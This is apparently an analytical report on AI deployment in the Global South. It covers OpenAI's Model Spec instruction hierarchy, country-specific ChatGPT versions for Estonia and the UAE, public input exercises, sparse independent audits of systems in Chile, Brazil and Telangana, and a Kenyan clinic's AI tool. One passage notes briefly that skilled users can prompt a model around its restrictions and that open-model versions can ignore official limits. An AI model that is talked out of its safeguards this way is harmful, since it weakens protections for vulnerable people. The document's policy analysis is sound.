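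President Paul Kagame won 99% of the vote in 2024, and his government has jailed critics and opposition politicians. A health worker could probably complain about a slow chatbot without much risk, but it would take more courage to question why the government wants it, or to campaign against a presidential priority or the state's use of medical records. An AI developer in Rwanda could repeat the mistake of Ethiopia's donors by following the government's goals when some citizens have no safe way to oppose them.

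Kenyans could at least challenge their government's health agreement with the United States in court. Rwandans have a data protection law from 2021 and an authority to enforce it, but the authority is part of the government that signed the deals. A patient who did not want an AI system involved in a diagnosis could object only if they knew the clinic was using one. OpenAI and Anthropic could help without confronting the government, by publishing the terms on data and giving patients a way to complain directly to the companies.

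Rwanda has researchers who can evaluate such systems critically. The University of Rwanda approved the Babyl study, the health ministry cleared it, and its authors included staff of the public body that insured most of Babyl's patients. They still reported that the service had mainly reached people who were already better off. But the interviews ended in January 2023 and the study came out in 2026, more than two years after Babyl closed.

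## Country versions of ChatGPT and public input into model rules

A Rwandan clinic that uses an OpenAI model also gets OpenAI's rules on how the model should behave. A contract can settle who pays and who keeps the records, but OpenAI's rules determine which of the clinic's instructions the model will follow. OpenAI has tried to fit its models to more people by adapting ChatGPT for particular countries and by asking members of the public how its models should answer difficult questions.

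### How a rule reaches a nurse

A model first learns from a huge collection of text, then from further training in which the developer rewards the kinds of answer it wants. OpenAI describes the behaviour it aims for in a public rulebook, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec is mainly for people to read and debate, and leaves out much of the detail of training. A ministry can still check a model against it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025) found no detailed specification for the models of Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or three Chinese companies.

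A deployed model can receive conflicting instructions from several people. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks these instructions in five levels. The table uses "deployer" for what OpenAI calls a "developer", a customer that builds a product on its models.

| Level | Who writes the instruction | Who can override it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody, unless OpenAI rewrites the Spec |
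| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages it adds to a conversation | OpenAI |
| Developer | The deployer, with some defaults from OpenAI | OpenAI |
| User | The person typing, with some defaults from OpenAI | The deployer and OpenAI |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as weak defaults on matters such as tone | Anyone, even by implication |

OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since, most recently on 29 October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, compared the new version with the old in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found this ranking fundamentally the same.

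Suppose a health ministry builds an assistant for nurses on one of OpenAI's models and tells it to follow the national malaria guideline and answer in three sentences. A nurse asks, in her own language, how to treat a feverish 12-kilogram child. Without the ministry's instructions, the model would rely on its training and OpenAI's defaults, and might write a long answer covering several drugs. Because the ministry's instructions outrank OpenAI's defaults on style, the nurse gets a three-sentence answer with the drug in the national guideline. The ministry's instructions also outrank the nurse's if she asks for a drug it has ruled out.

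Suppose the ministry also tells the assistant to list patients who criticise the government. OpenAI bars the use of its models for persecution or mass surveillance in every deployment, so the model should refuse that instruction and keep helping the nurse with malaria. She may never learn about either instruction, because users often can't see what a deployer has told a model.

The nurse has less authority than anyone else involved. OpenAI argues in its defence that deployers who restrict their users too much will lose them to competitors. That may be true of shopping apps, but a nurse in a state clinic has to use what the ministry provides. Her patients have about as little choice as Easterly's villager with the pothole, who could not choose between agencies.

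The model may also fail to follow the ranking. OpenAI accepts that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, because training can lag behind a new version, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and cannot cover every situation. It also notes that a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that fail elsewhere. A rural clinic working in a less common language is a likely place for such failures. OpenAI has published tests for the Spec and reports broad improvement over time, but it presents the results by section of the Spec, so a ministry would still need to test the model in its own language.

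### Whose social norms?

The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec makes local context more important. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Care includes following relevant social and professional norms, which OpenAI also added as a default. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to exercise good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

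Members of a community may disagree about what its norms are. If a young woman asks an assistant how to turn down a marriage that her family has arranged, a model that respects local norms could suggest patience and a talk with her elders, while one that supports her agency could explain her legal rights. Buiter's question about who "the country" is can therefore arise in a single conversation.

Mowshowitz approved of the five values but pointed out that they frequently conflict. He thought many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. The more a model has to rely on its own judgement in such cases, the harder it will be for a ministry to predict its answers.

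### What OpenAI offers governments

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025. It offered to help governments build data centres and to provide their citizens with a customised ChatGPT. It also asked partner countries to invest in Stargate, its American-led data centre project.

American aims are clearest in the Emirati partnership, Stargate UAE. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes the project as strengthening American infrastructure while helping allies get access to AI. It also mentions the United Arab Emirates' commitment to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. In return, the Emirates would become the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide.

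Aid has long served donors' interests as well as recipients', and a country can benefit from a project that also benefits Washington. But OpenAI co-ordinates with the US government, which the partner country's voters cannot remove. That government can have AI models shut off, as it did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026.

Model localisation means adapting a shared AI model to a country's languages, laws and norms. OpenAI set out its rules for this on 6 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), governments consistently ask for "sovereign AI they can build with us", because few countries could develop a leading model themselves. The policy allows localisation to change ChatGPT's language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts it presents.

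If a country's law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. It must also identify anything it has added.

Omitting facts to comply with the law can still change the balance of an answer. Suppose a fair answer about a government's record would contain five favourable facts and five critical ones, but the law bans three of the critical ones. The user sees five favourable facts, two critical ones and a notice of the omission. The notice is useful because the user then knows to look elsewhere, and censored newspapers seldom print one. It helps much less if the law has also removed other sources or if looking for them is dangerous.

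### Where the promise about facts stops

OpenAI's promise about facts applies to products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI encouraged but did not require businesses that build on its models and organisations with ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles.

Objectivity is also a default that deployers can change. OpenAI promises never to use its own hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT, but deployers make no such promise, and under the October 2026 version of the Spec they can still explicitly ask the model to take a particular perspective. So a ministry could tell its assistant to present the government's view without breaking the Spec, as long as it did not use the assistant for anything OpenAI forbids everywhere, such as targeted manipulation.

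There are good reasons to allow this. A trade union may want an assistant that argues for its members, and a museum may want one that speaks as a historical figure. OpenAI adds that anyone can get an answer under the stricter rules by using ChatGPT itself. But a patient using a state health service's assistant would first have to suspect that it had been told to take a side.

OpenAI's promise about facts therefore limits how it will change ChatGPT for a government, but puts much weaker limits on what the government may do with the same model in its own service. Any country that joins OpenAI's programme, including those in Horizon 1000, should find out whether it is getting a version of ChatGPT or a model to use in its own service.

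### Estonia's schools

The localisation policy gives one example, a pilot of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods. The pilot is part of ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's education product. In February 2025, OpenAI agreed to supply it to Estonian secondary schools, starting with the tenth and eleventh grades that September.

This kind of adaptation seldom conflicts with OpenAI's rules. A pupil benefits if the assistant solves an equation the way her teacher does, and nothing in the Spec prevents that. Estonia also had its own national AI programme for schools, AI Leap, which is some evidence that Estonians, unlike the nurses in the clinic example, chose the purpose.

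Schools have less say over how the model treats children. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, which the company developed with expert guidance. OpenAI describes these safeguards alongside the hard rules that deployers cannot override. Releasebot's collection of company announcements, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), records that OpenAI revised its guidance on teenagers again in August 2026. Estonian parents may well approve of both changes. If they did not, they could press their schools to stop using the product, but they could not vote to amend the rules.

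OpenAI reported no results from the pilot when it published the policy. To find out whether localisation helps, researchers would have to compare the Estonian version with ordinary ChatGPT in similar classes, because comparing it with no assistant would only show whether having an assistant helps. They would also need to ask teachers which version they prefer, since the local version might still be worth having for that reason even if pupils did equally well with both.

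### The Emirati version

On the day OpenAI published its policy, the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi company, on a different kind of local version, a ChatGPT adapted for the United Arab Emirates (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). It would be fluent in the local dialect of Arabic and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the Emirates hoped it would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

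OpenAI officials told Semafor that the version was for the country's government. They said the company would continue to offer the global version of ChatGPT in the Emirates. It would adjust that version where Emirati law prohibits content and tell users when a restriction applied. Albergotti gave the example of a country that bans promoting gay rights, where ChatGPT might reply that a question about them breaks local law. OpenAI's policy, published the same day, does not mention the Emirates.

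The claim about the monarchy's line is only moderately strong evidence because it comes from one unnamed person and describes what the Emirates wanted, which OpenAI may have refused. The details were still under discussion at the time.

If the report is right, whether the plan breaks OpenAI's rules depends on who uses the result. A press officer who uses it to draft a minister's speech knows whose views the speech should express, and would have written much the same thing without AI. A resident who asks a government website about a jailed activist may mistake a political answer for a neutral one. The phrase "government use" could cover both cases. OpenAI's promise about the balance of facts might not apply in either case, because the government would be the deployer. The ban on manipulation should still protect the resident, but OpenAI would have to decide when an official viewpoint becomes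 manipulation.

The current status of an Emirati version is unclear. The release notes that Releasebot had collected by early December 2026 do not mention one, though this proves little, since a product for one government might never appear in public release notes. The notes mention the Emirates only in connection with "inference residency", an arrangement under which the model runs on computers in the country. This gives control over where the model runs but not over what it says, and it can restrict the choice of models. GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI released in October, was not available under the arrangement.

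The Emirates also have an influence that aid recipients lack, as a source of funding for OpenAI. G42's chairman is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Albergotti reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was trying to raise a further $50 billion, for which Abu Dhabi could again be crucial. World Bank staff found it hard to refuse governments they were supposed to lend to, and OpenAI may find it at least as hard to refuse a government it hopes will invest. If the Emirati version follows local wishes closely, that will be evidence of the Emirati state's bargaining power, but not of whether residents wanted it.

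### Fixed rules and local control

OpenAI's root rules limit local control. OpenAI says any employee can propose a change to the Spec and a broad group of staff approves the final text. Dozens of people have contributed, from departments including research, law and global affairs. No government or patients' group has a vote. One of the Spec's three stated goals is to maintain the company's "license to operate", which the 2025 version explained as protecting OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. A ministry has no particular reason to share that goal, though it is a reasonable one for a company.

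Even careful, well-meaning rules contain contestable values. OpenAI gives great weight to intellectual freedom. In one of its examples, a person wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without a lecture on ethics. Many health ministries would prefer that the model include the lecture. They could ask for it in their own services, because this rule is a default, but they could not change how ChatGPT answers everyone else in the country.

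But local control can also mean control by the people citizens most need protection from. The Anuak in Ethiopia would have been safer with a rule their government could not set aside. OpenAI's ban on helping with persecution or mass surveillance is meant to be such a rule, and Mowshowitz found that the October revision left it unchanged.

A rule inside a model is a more believable threat than a condition on aid, because enforcing it doesn't require stopping the whole service. To punish abuses in Gambella, donors would have had to suspend money that also paid teachers and nurses. A model can refuse to list the government's critics and still tell a nurse how much medicine to give.

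But the protection has gaps. A model can assess a request only from the information it has. If an official asks it to sort a table of names by district and employer, the table looks the same whether the official is planning a vaccination campaign or a round of arrests. Skilled users can also sometimes use prompts to get around a model's restrictions, as Albergotti noted.

The exception for local law is a larger gap. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI ruled out localisation that overrides its more important principles "except as it relates to legal compliance". The bans on persecution and other severe harms have no such exception. On paper, then, OpenAI protects citizens well against a model that helps the police find a dissident, but less well against one that leaves out what the dissident wrote. Whoever controls the legislature can use the exception, but a village that wants its own rule followed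 has no equivalent. An elected parliament might use the exception to enforce a ban on publishing opinion polls just before a vote, and an autocrat might use it to hide a massacre.

Governments and their opponents can also avoid OpenAI by using open models. Albergotti expects states to find AI harder to control than social media, because people can run open models on their own phones and dissidents can share versions that ignore official restrictions. A government can also train an open model to repeat its views. OpenAI's rules would not protect that model's users, which gives the company some reason to accept a limited local version to keep the government as a customer. That reasoning is sound as long as the company would give up the customer if the government demanded too much.

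The case for a fixed rule is strongest when the rule protects people who have no vote and no other service to turn to. It is weaker for rules about taste or politics, on which decent people and countries disagree. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) opens with the view that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

### Asking a thousand people

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to bring the public into writing the rules. The two best documented exercises were about the same size.

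| | Anthropic, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | About 1,000 American adults | About 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States |
| Task | Vote on possible rules for a chatbot and suggest others | Rank four answers to each of at least five prompts, and explain the choices |
| Who wrote the material | Researchers wrote a few opening statements; participants added more than 1,000 | OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers |
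| What changed | An experimental model, and later one principle for Claude | Some wording in the Model Spec |
| Who decided | Anthropic | OpenAI, through internal review |

Anthropic ran its experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements. The researchers merged similar statements, turned those with broad support into a "constitution" (Anthropic's name for the written principles it trains a model on), and trained a small model with it. About half of the ideas in this public constitution overlapped with those in the one Anthropic's staff had written. The model did as well as a comparison model on tests of language and mathematics, and showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes.

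The experiment showed that a company could use public votes to train a working model without making it less capable. But Anthropic kept its own constitution for its products. When it released the Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. That is a real change, but a small one given more than 1,000 suggestions, and people outside the United States had no part in the exercise.

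According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025), the company used pilot studies with about 1,000 people to inform some changes to its Model Spec. Participants in a larger exercise that August were originally from more than 50 countries. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own languages.

Few participants had read the Spec, so OpenAI gave it to one of its own models, had the model rank the same answers, and compared the two sets of rankings. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, most strongly on honesty, fairness and objectivity. They disagreed more about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

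The 80% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Four answers form six pairs. If OpenAI counted agreement pair by pair, a random ranking would match a person's on three of the six on average, and 80% means a match on nearly five. OpenAI also warned that it had trained the ranking model on human preference data, so the model may have agreed with people partly because it had learned what people like, regardless of what the Spec contained.

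An average can also hide disagreement in a single country. If a third of the participants lived in the United States, about 667 lived in the other 18 countries, or 37 in each on average. If all 37 people in one country had rejected a rule that everybody else accepted, overall support would still have been above 96%. OpenAI acknowledged that disagreement among participants was important but left it for later research, although it is the main thing to study for a company that wants to know what to change in a national version.

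### What the public could not change

OpenAI chose the prompts' subjects before anyone took part. It later explained that the prompts covered principles already in the February 2025 Spec that people might plausibly see as subjective. Participants could write their own criteria for a good answer, and OpenAI has since published a dataset of such criteria and how people rated them. But someone worried mostly about who would store a patient's questions had no prompt on which to raise that concern. The same kind of agenda-setting limited consultation on national poverty plans.

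After the survey, researchers and an AI model drafted possible changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers weighed them against safety policy and product plans. The company adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. It did not take the final proposals back to the participants. OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes that ranked higher in its hierarchy of instructions. The public therefore had the most influence over defaults, which users and deployers can often change, and the least over rules that only OpenAI can change.

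LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, describes the main outcomes. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Many participants also wanted models to write political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale targeting. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed that decision until it had done more research.

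The refusal on tailored political content is easy to defend. A person who ranks four answers to one prompt sees a single harmless letter to a voter, but the company has to consider a campaign requesting ten million different letters. OpenAI pointed out that its study was not designed to capture such effects. A longer process, in which participants heard the evidence and discussed it, might have reached the same decision with more authority.

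Still, as often happens in aid, OpenAI accepted a clarification that fit its existing principles and rejected or postponed the requests that did not. A developer that cites public input as a source of legitimacy should be able to name a rule it changed even though its own staff preferred the old one. Without such an example, the exercise is good market research that may well improve the product, but it gives the public no control over the rules.

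### Where participation might matter more

These limits are common in AI. Delgado, Yang, Madaio and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023). The paper places projects on a scale from consultation to ownership. Most projects asked people for their views on parts of a design, and few let those people decide what to build or whether to build it.

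Suresh, Tseng, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, thought that general-purpose models make the problem worse because no affected community can do much to shape a model that is supposed to work for everyone. For example, a nurse in a survey of 1,000 people has a thousandth of the say over a model that will also write poems and computer code. Suresh and colleagues recommended involving people elsewhere, in developing shared rules and tools for a field such as medicine and in designing each application.

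In OpenAI's ranking, both of these would mostly count as deployers' instructions, the highest level open to anyone outside the company. If nurses and patients helped write the ministry's instructions for the malaria assistant, their wishes would outrank those of any single user and most of OpenAI's defaults. They could also discuss things that no model rulebook covers, such as whether the clinic should pay for an assistant at all while it keeps running out of medicine.

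This would not help where the ministry refuses to share the task, and the people who most need a say often live under such ministries. The nurses also could not change a root rule that suited them badly. But a few dozen people who know the clinic could decide most of what the assistant does there each day, and the ministry would not need OpenAI's permission to invite them.

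## Audits of AI systems in the Global South: who pays and who publishes

Nurses who help write an assistant's instructions still need to know whether it follows them and whether their patients do better as a result. A developer has usage figures and its own tests, but these don't show what happened to the people the system scored or advised. To find that out, someone independent of the company and the ministry has to examine the system and be free to publish the results.

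### Fewer than twenty in ten years

In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) tried to count how often this happens. They write for Eticas, an organisation that audits AI systems. They define an audit as a structured, independent assessment of a specific system that is in use or nearly so. It must examine the system's training data, behaviour or effects and produce documented findings. They exclude journalism, campaigning and reviews of a whole country's readiness for AI.

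Fewer than twenty independent audits and assessments were published in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia combined, according to a July 2026 count. The count included no fully published audit of a deployed system in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Researchers had meanwhile recorded 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Algoritmos en el Estado* (2025) reports 117 in Chile alone.

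Galdon Clavell and Magaard's count is rough, because they do not explain how they searched and the cases they list do not add up to their total. They name six published audits, three of which tested commercial face or speech recognition in India rather than public systems. Including looser assessments, such as 13 of their own and more than a dozen by a Chilean university group, brings the total above 30. They also leave out medical research. *Beyond technology*, a Brazilian study of 122,703 alarms from a hospital AI system, might meet their definition if its authors were independent of the developer. But even if the true number were three times their figure, most of the 234 systems would remain unexamined.

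### A model of where the state had already looked

The main example is a child-welfare system in an unnamed Latin American country. Every month it ranked children by risk so that local children's offices could decide which families to contact first. It scored 3.9 million children using 280 variables from seven administrative sources. Eticas audited the system in 2019 and 2020 at the prompting of the international institution that had funded it.

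The details match Chile's Child Alert System. Valderrama's *Sistema Alerta Niñez y la predicción del riesgo de vulneración de derechos* describes that system, partly from documents obtained under Chile's transparency law. The auditors have not confirmed that it is the system they audited, but the two accounts agree on the number of children, the number of variables and what the model predicts.

The ministry wanted to find children whose rights were at risk. No database records that directly, so the model's builders needed something measurable to predict instead. They tested five options and chose entry into a protection programme that separates a child from the family, because the model could predict it best. But officials separate a child only if they know about the case, a judge agrees and a programme has room. The model therefore learned from the state's past separations, which leave out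 many children who suffer serious harm.

Suppose that 20 in every 1,000 children suffer serious harm in both a poor district and a rich one. In the poor district, where more families use public services, officials discover ten of the 20 and separate them from their families. In the rich district they separate two. A model trained on separations will rate poor children as five times as likely to be at risk, although the true risk is the same.

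The auditors found that predicted risk rose as parents' education and the municipality's income fell, and concluded that the model in practice detected poverty. This pattern alone does not prove their conclusion, because poverty may also increase the real risk. But because the model's target was separation, nobody could tell how much of the pattern came from real risk and how much from official attention.

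The builders left indigenous status out of the model, but indigenous children still received higher risk scores. The model rated citizens as high risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. Many migrant children have no national identity number, so they were probably missing from the records. The model also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, although its builders had trained it only on younger children.

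The model's headline accuracy score of 0.94 was also misleading. It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who was later separated above a randomly chosen child who was not. Caseworkers need to know how well the alerts work, which this score does not measure. The system suggests alerts for the 5% of children with the highest scores, or 50,000 in a population of one million children. About three children in 1,000 are separated, which is 3,000 in the same population. The auditors found a detection rate of 73%, so alerts would cover 2,190 of these children and miss 810. Only about one alert in 23 would concern a child who was later separated.

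The builders of Chile's system argued that bias mattered less because a high score led to an offer of voluntary help. According to the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales, officials came to describe the score as just one input into a caseworker's decision. The builders' argument is a reasonable defence of the false alarms, since an unnecessary offer of help does limited harm, but it doesn't address the 810 children without an alert.

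Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it. They were free to withhold it without giving a reason, and Galdon Clavell and Magaard report none. Confidentiality terms still prevent the auditors from naming the country. The auditors do not know whether the ministry adopted any of their recommendations, and they assume the system is still running.

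### What readers can check when an audit is public

Eticas also wrote the Inter-American Development Bank's *Robô Laura* (2021), an audit of Robot Laura, an AI system that warns hospital staff in Brazil when a patient's condition is likely to worsen. It is the only fully published audit in Latin America that Eticas knows of in which the developer co-operated with the auditors. The bank, which lends to governments in Latin America and the Caribbean, commissioned the audit. The bank says the developer was already a partner in its AI programme and volunteered to take part.

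The bank and the auditors agreed to test for bias by sex and age only, so the audit could not show whether Laura worked less well for black or poor patients. The developer supplied 2,874 records from one hospital. Eticas concluded that Laura predicted risk less well for women aged 18 to 39, and recommended warning hospitals that it underestimated these women's risk.

The tables are public, so anyone can check that conclusion, and the evidence for it is thin. Laura missed one of the 12 women in this age group who died (8.3%) and one of the 20 men (5%). If it had caught that one woman, women would have had the lower miss rate. The auditors also cited a gap in the reliability of Laura's warnings, but that gap is in the opposite direction. Laura rated 28 women and 28 men of this age as high risk, and 11 of the women and 19 of the men died. It therefore overestimated risk more often for young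 women than for young men.

Among all adults under 60, Laura missed five of 64 deaths in women and three of 80 in men. That difference is worth a larger study, but it is not a firm finding. Nobody outside the institutions involved can check the child-welfare report in this way.

### Telangana: a year without access

In the Indian state of Telangana, outside auditors could not examine Samagra Vedika at all. The state government uses this system, which combines official databases, to check who qualifies for subsidised food, pensions and other benefits. Names and addresses vary between databases, so the software estimates how likely two records are to belong to the same person. Someone must decide how strong a match has to be. A low threshold finds more fraud, but it also wrongly lists more people as owning someone else's car.

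This seems to have happened to Maher Bee, who lost access to subsidised grain because the system wrongly listed her family as owning a car. The Pulitzer Center, an American journalism organisation, supported the Al Jazeera investigation that reported her case.

Amnesty International (2024) spent a year trying to audit the system. The state had bought it from a private company, Posidex, and officials refused requests for the code and data, saying the company had rights over them. Indian law allows disclosure of trade secrets when the public interest is greater, but the officials had not considered whether it was. Amnesty's researchers then hoped to test the company's general-purpose product with invented records, but it cost too much. According to the Pulitzer Center, a journalist who had requested files for the Al Jazeera investigation never received them, even after an appeals authority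 ordered their release.

Jayesh Ranjan, a senior state official, told Al Jazeera that the earlier in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. That is a good reason not to return to the old system, but it does not show how often the new one is wrong. The state later used Samagra Vedika for new ration cards. In South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, an official said that Al Jazeera had highlighted a single wrongful exclusion and that staff checked personally when the system overlooked someone. But Al Jazeera had collected testimony from dozens of people. Outsiders cannot establish the error rate without access to the system.

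### Funders chose the questions

The money for an evaluation affected what the evaluators could ask as well as whether they could publish.

| System | Who paid for the evaluation | What evaluators could examine | What became public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child-welfare model | The institution that funded the system | Broad access to data, under a confidentiality agreement | An anonymised summary, six years later |
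| Robot Laura | Inter-American Development Bank | Records from one hospital, for bias by sex and age | The full report |
| Samagra Vedika | Amnesty International | Public documents and replies to information requests | Amnesty's methods and concerns |
| Thirteen projects in Africa and Asia | GIZ, the German aid agency | Code, data and models that the teams shared | The method, with worked examples |

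Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas assessed GIZ projects that included landslide warnings in Rwanda, estimates of coffee yields in Uganda and crop maps in Telangana. It assessed most of them at an early stage, when problems were easy to fix. For the coffee system, it recommended a better balance of men and women in the training data and removing farmers' identities before any public release.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not call these assessments audits, because Eticas had adapted its method to the needs of GIZ's programme. The assessments were done too early to show how farmers fare with the finished product. They covered bias, privacy, reliability, governance and security, none of which directly addresses whether farmers wanted the system. The only account of the results comes from Eticas, which does not say how much of its advice the teams followed. The value of an outside evaluation that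 a developer cites therefore depends partly on who chose the questions and whether the evaluators could have published a bad result.

### Five conditions on the money

The Inter-American Development Bank has said that audits should be a requirement for AI that directly affects people's well-being. It also published a guide by a Chilean law professor, Aránguiz Villagrán (2022), in *Algorithmic Audit for Decision-Making or Decision Support Systems*. But Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of no major funder that makes independent evaluation a binding condition. They want funders to write five commitments into their agreements:

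- Pay for independent evaluation from the project's own budget, from design through to use, and in proportion to the system's power over people.
- Evaluate effects on people, with the help of communities and local experts, and not just the model.
- Add AI risks to the checks and evaluations that funders already carry out.
- Agree on publication in the contract, before anyone knows the findings.
- Spend on open tools and data that work with any company's model.

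The publication clause has the strongest case, since it would have obliged the institutions to release the child-welfare report. The paper cites research on large, publicly funded heart trials, in which the share reporting positive results fell from 57% to 8% after registration became compulsory. But registration also makes researchers state in advance what they will measure, which a publication clause alone would not do. Rules also need enforcement. Fewer than 5% of the employers covered by a New York City law on hiring software published the bias audit it required.

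Auditors could also lose access to data if publication were compulsory. The ministry shared its data on children under a confidentiality agreement, and it might have refused if it had expected a public report. A funder could insist on publication, but as the World Bank's policy loans showed, funders often don't carry out threats to stop paying. The threat would be more believable if the funder paid for a trial first and released money for expansion only after the evaluation was public, because few patients would depend on the service at that stage.

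Measuring an AI system's effects is expensive because it requires a comparison with people who went without the system, as researchers did in a Kenyan clinic chain. Like USAID's audit rules, a requirement to do this would burden small local groups most. Basing the requirement on how much power the system has over people would spare small projects with harmless tools, but not a small charity whose software decides who gets food.

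Conditions set by funders would also address only part of the problem. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate dedicated funding for AI in development at $350 million to $600 million a year, mostly from about a dozen institutions. Brazil's national AI plan alone commits about $4.25 billion for 2024 to 2028, or $850 million a year, with less than 0.5% for oversight. Galdon Clavell and Magaard reply that governments can put the same conditions into their own contracts and budgets. But Telangana's government bought Samagra Vedika from a company and then refused to release its code, so it has little reason to adopt such conditions voluntarily.

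### Who should be able to demand an audit

A funder that uses its power to obtain accountability is imposing conditionality again, because a foreign institution would be telling a government what to disclose about its own services. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recognise this danger and argue that evaluators should come from, and stay in, the regions that use the systems.

This would give local people the jobs and expertise, but the funder would still decide when an evaluation was needed. Even so, a duty to publish interferes less with a government's choices than a budget deficit target does, and citizens can use the findings against the funder as well as the government.

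Courts and public councils in Latin America already scrutinize some AI systems under domestic law, and they can continue after a grant ends. Argentine civil society groups challenged the facial recognition system that Buenos Aires used to find fugitives. Court-ordered examinations showed that officials had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list, and the court declared the system unconstitutional. In September 2025, Chile's transparency council examined automated systems that affect access to benefits and services. It found gaps in the available information, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026).

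Chile also pays for some of its own expertise. Its national research agency funded tools for measuring bias and describing algorithms to the public, according to the Ministerio de Hacienda's *Ministerios de Ciencia y Hacienda lanzan herramientas para un desarrollo responsable*. GobLab, a group at Adolfo Ibáñez University, presented the tools and has assessed more than a dozen public systems.

But local evaluators are not always independent. CSDA's *Alerta Ninez Child Welfare Predictive Risk Model (Proof of Concept)*, a New Zealand research centre's project page, records that researchers from the same university helped build the prototype for Chile's Child Alert System. Foreign money can also support local criticism, as it did when Canada's International Development Research Centre supported Valderrama's report on the system.

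Eticas also has an interest in the outcome, since its commercial arm sells audits and Galdon Clavell is president of the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, as the paper discloses. No independent response to the paper seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so its count and its description of the unreleased audits depend largely on an organisation that would gain from more auditing. The best outside support is a report by Derechos Digitales. If it describes the same child-welfare system, it confirms that the builders focused on family separation because the model predicted it best, and that they excluded the oldest children from the training data.

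## A Kenyan clinic chain and a Māori broadcaster: how much the users controlled

Independent audits of AI systems are scarce in the Global South, but researchers have tested one tool in Nairobi unusually thoroughly. Penda Health, a chain of clinics, built it on an OpenAI model to catch clinicians' mistakes. In New Zealand, the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku Media went further and trained its own speech recognition model. Both cases are among the most favourable for the claim that AI can serve local goals, though in both some local people had much more say than others.

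### How AI Consult works

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. Clinical officers treat everything from coughs to high blood pressure, often with no senior colleague to ask. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs inside the electronic record that they fill in during a visit. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works:

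1. The officer fills in part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on to the next part.
2. The software sends the record so far, without the patient's name or other identifiers, to OpenAI's model GPT-4o. It adds Penda's instructions, which summarise Kenyan treatment guidelines and give examples of serious and minor problems.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
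4. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell that the officer can ignore. Red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before going on.
5. The officer decides what to do. If the officer changes the record, the check runs again.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes an officer who diagnosed tonsillitis in a patient whose blood test also showed anaemia. After a warning from AI Consult, the officer added the anaemia to the diagnosis.

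### Who chose the problem and who fixed the tool

OpenAI credits the idea to Robert Korom, Penda's chief medical officer, who saw the potential of such models after ChatGPT came out. Both organisations have reasons to tell the story this way, but Penda's earlier work supports it. In 2019 and 2020, Penda built simple decision trees into its records to remind officers of the guidelines for common conditions. Within a year, while other improvements were also under way, adherence to the guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%. But the decision trees covered few conditions, and Penda wanted something broader. When a developer presents a local partner, it helps to ask whether the partner was working on the problem before the developer arrived.

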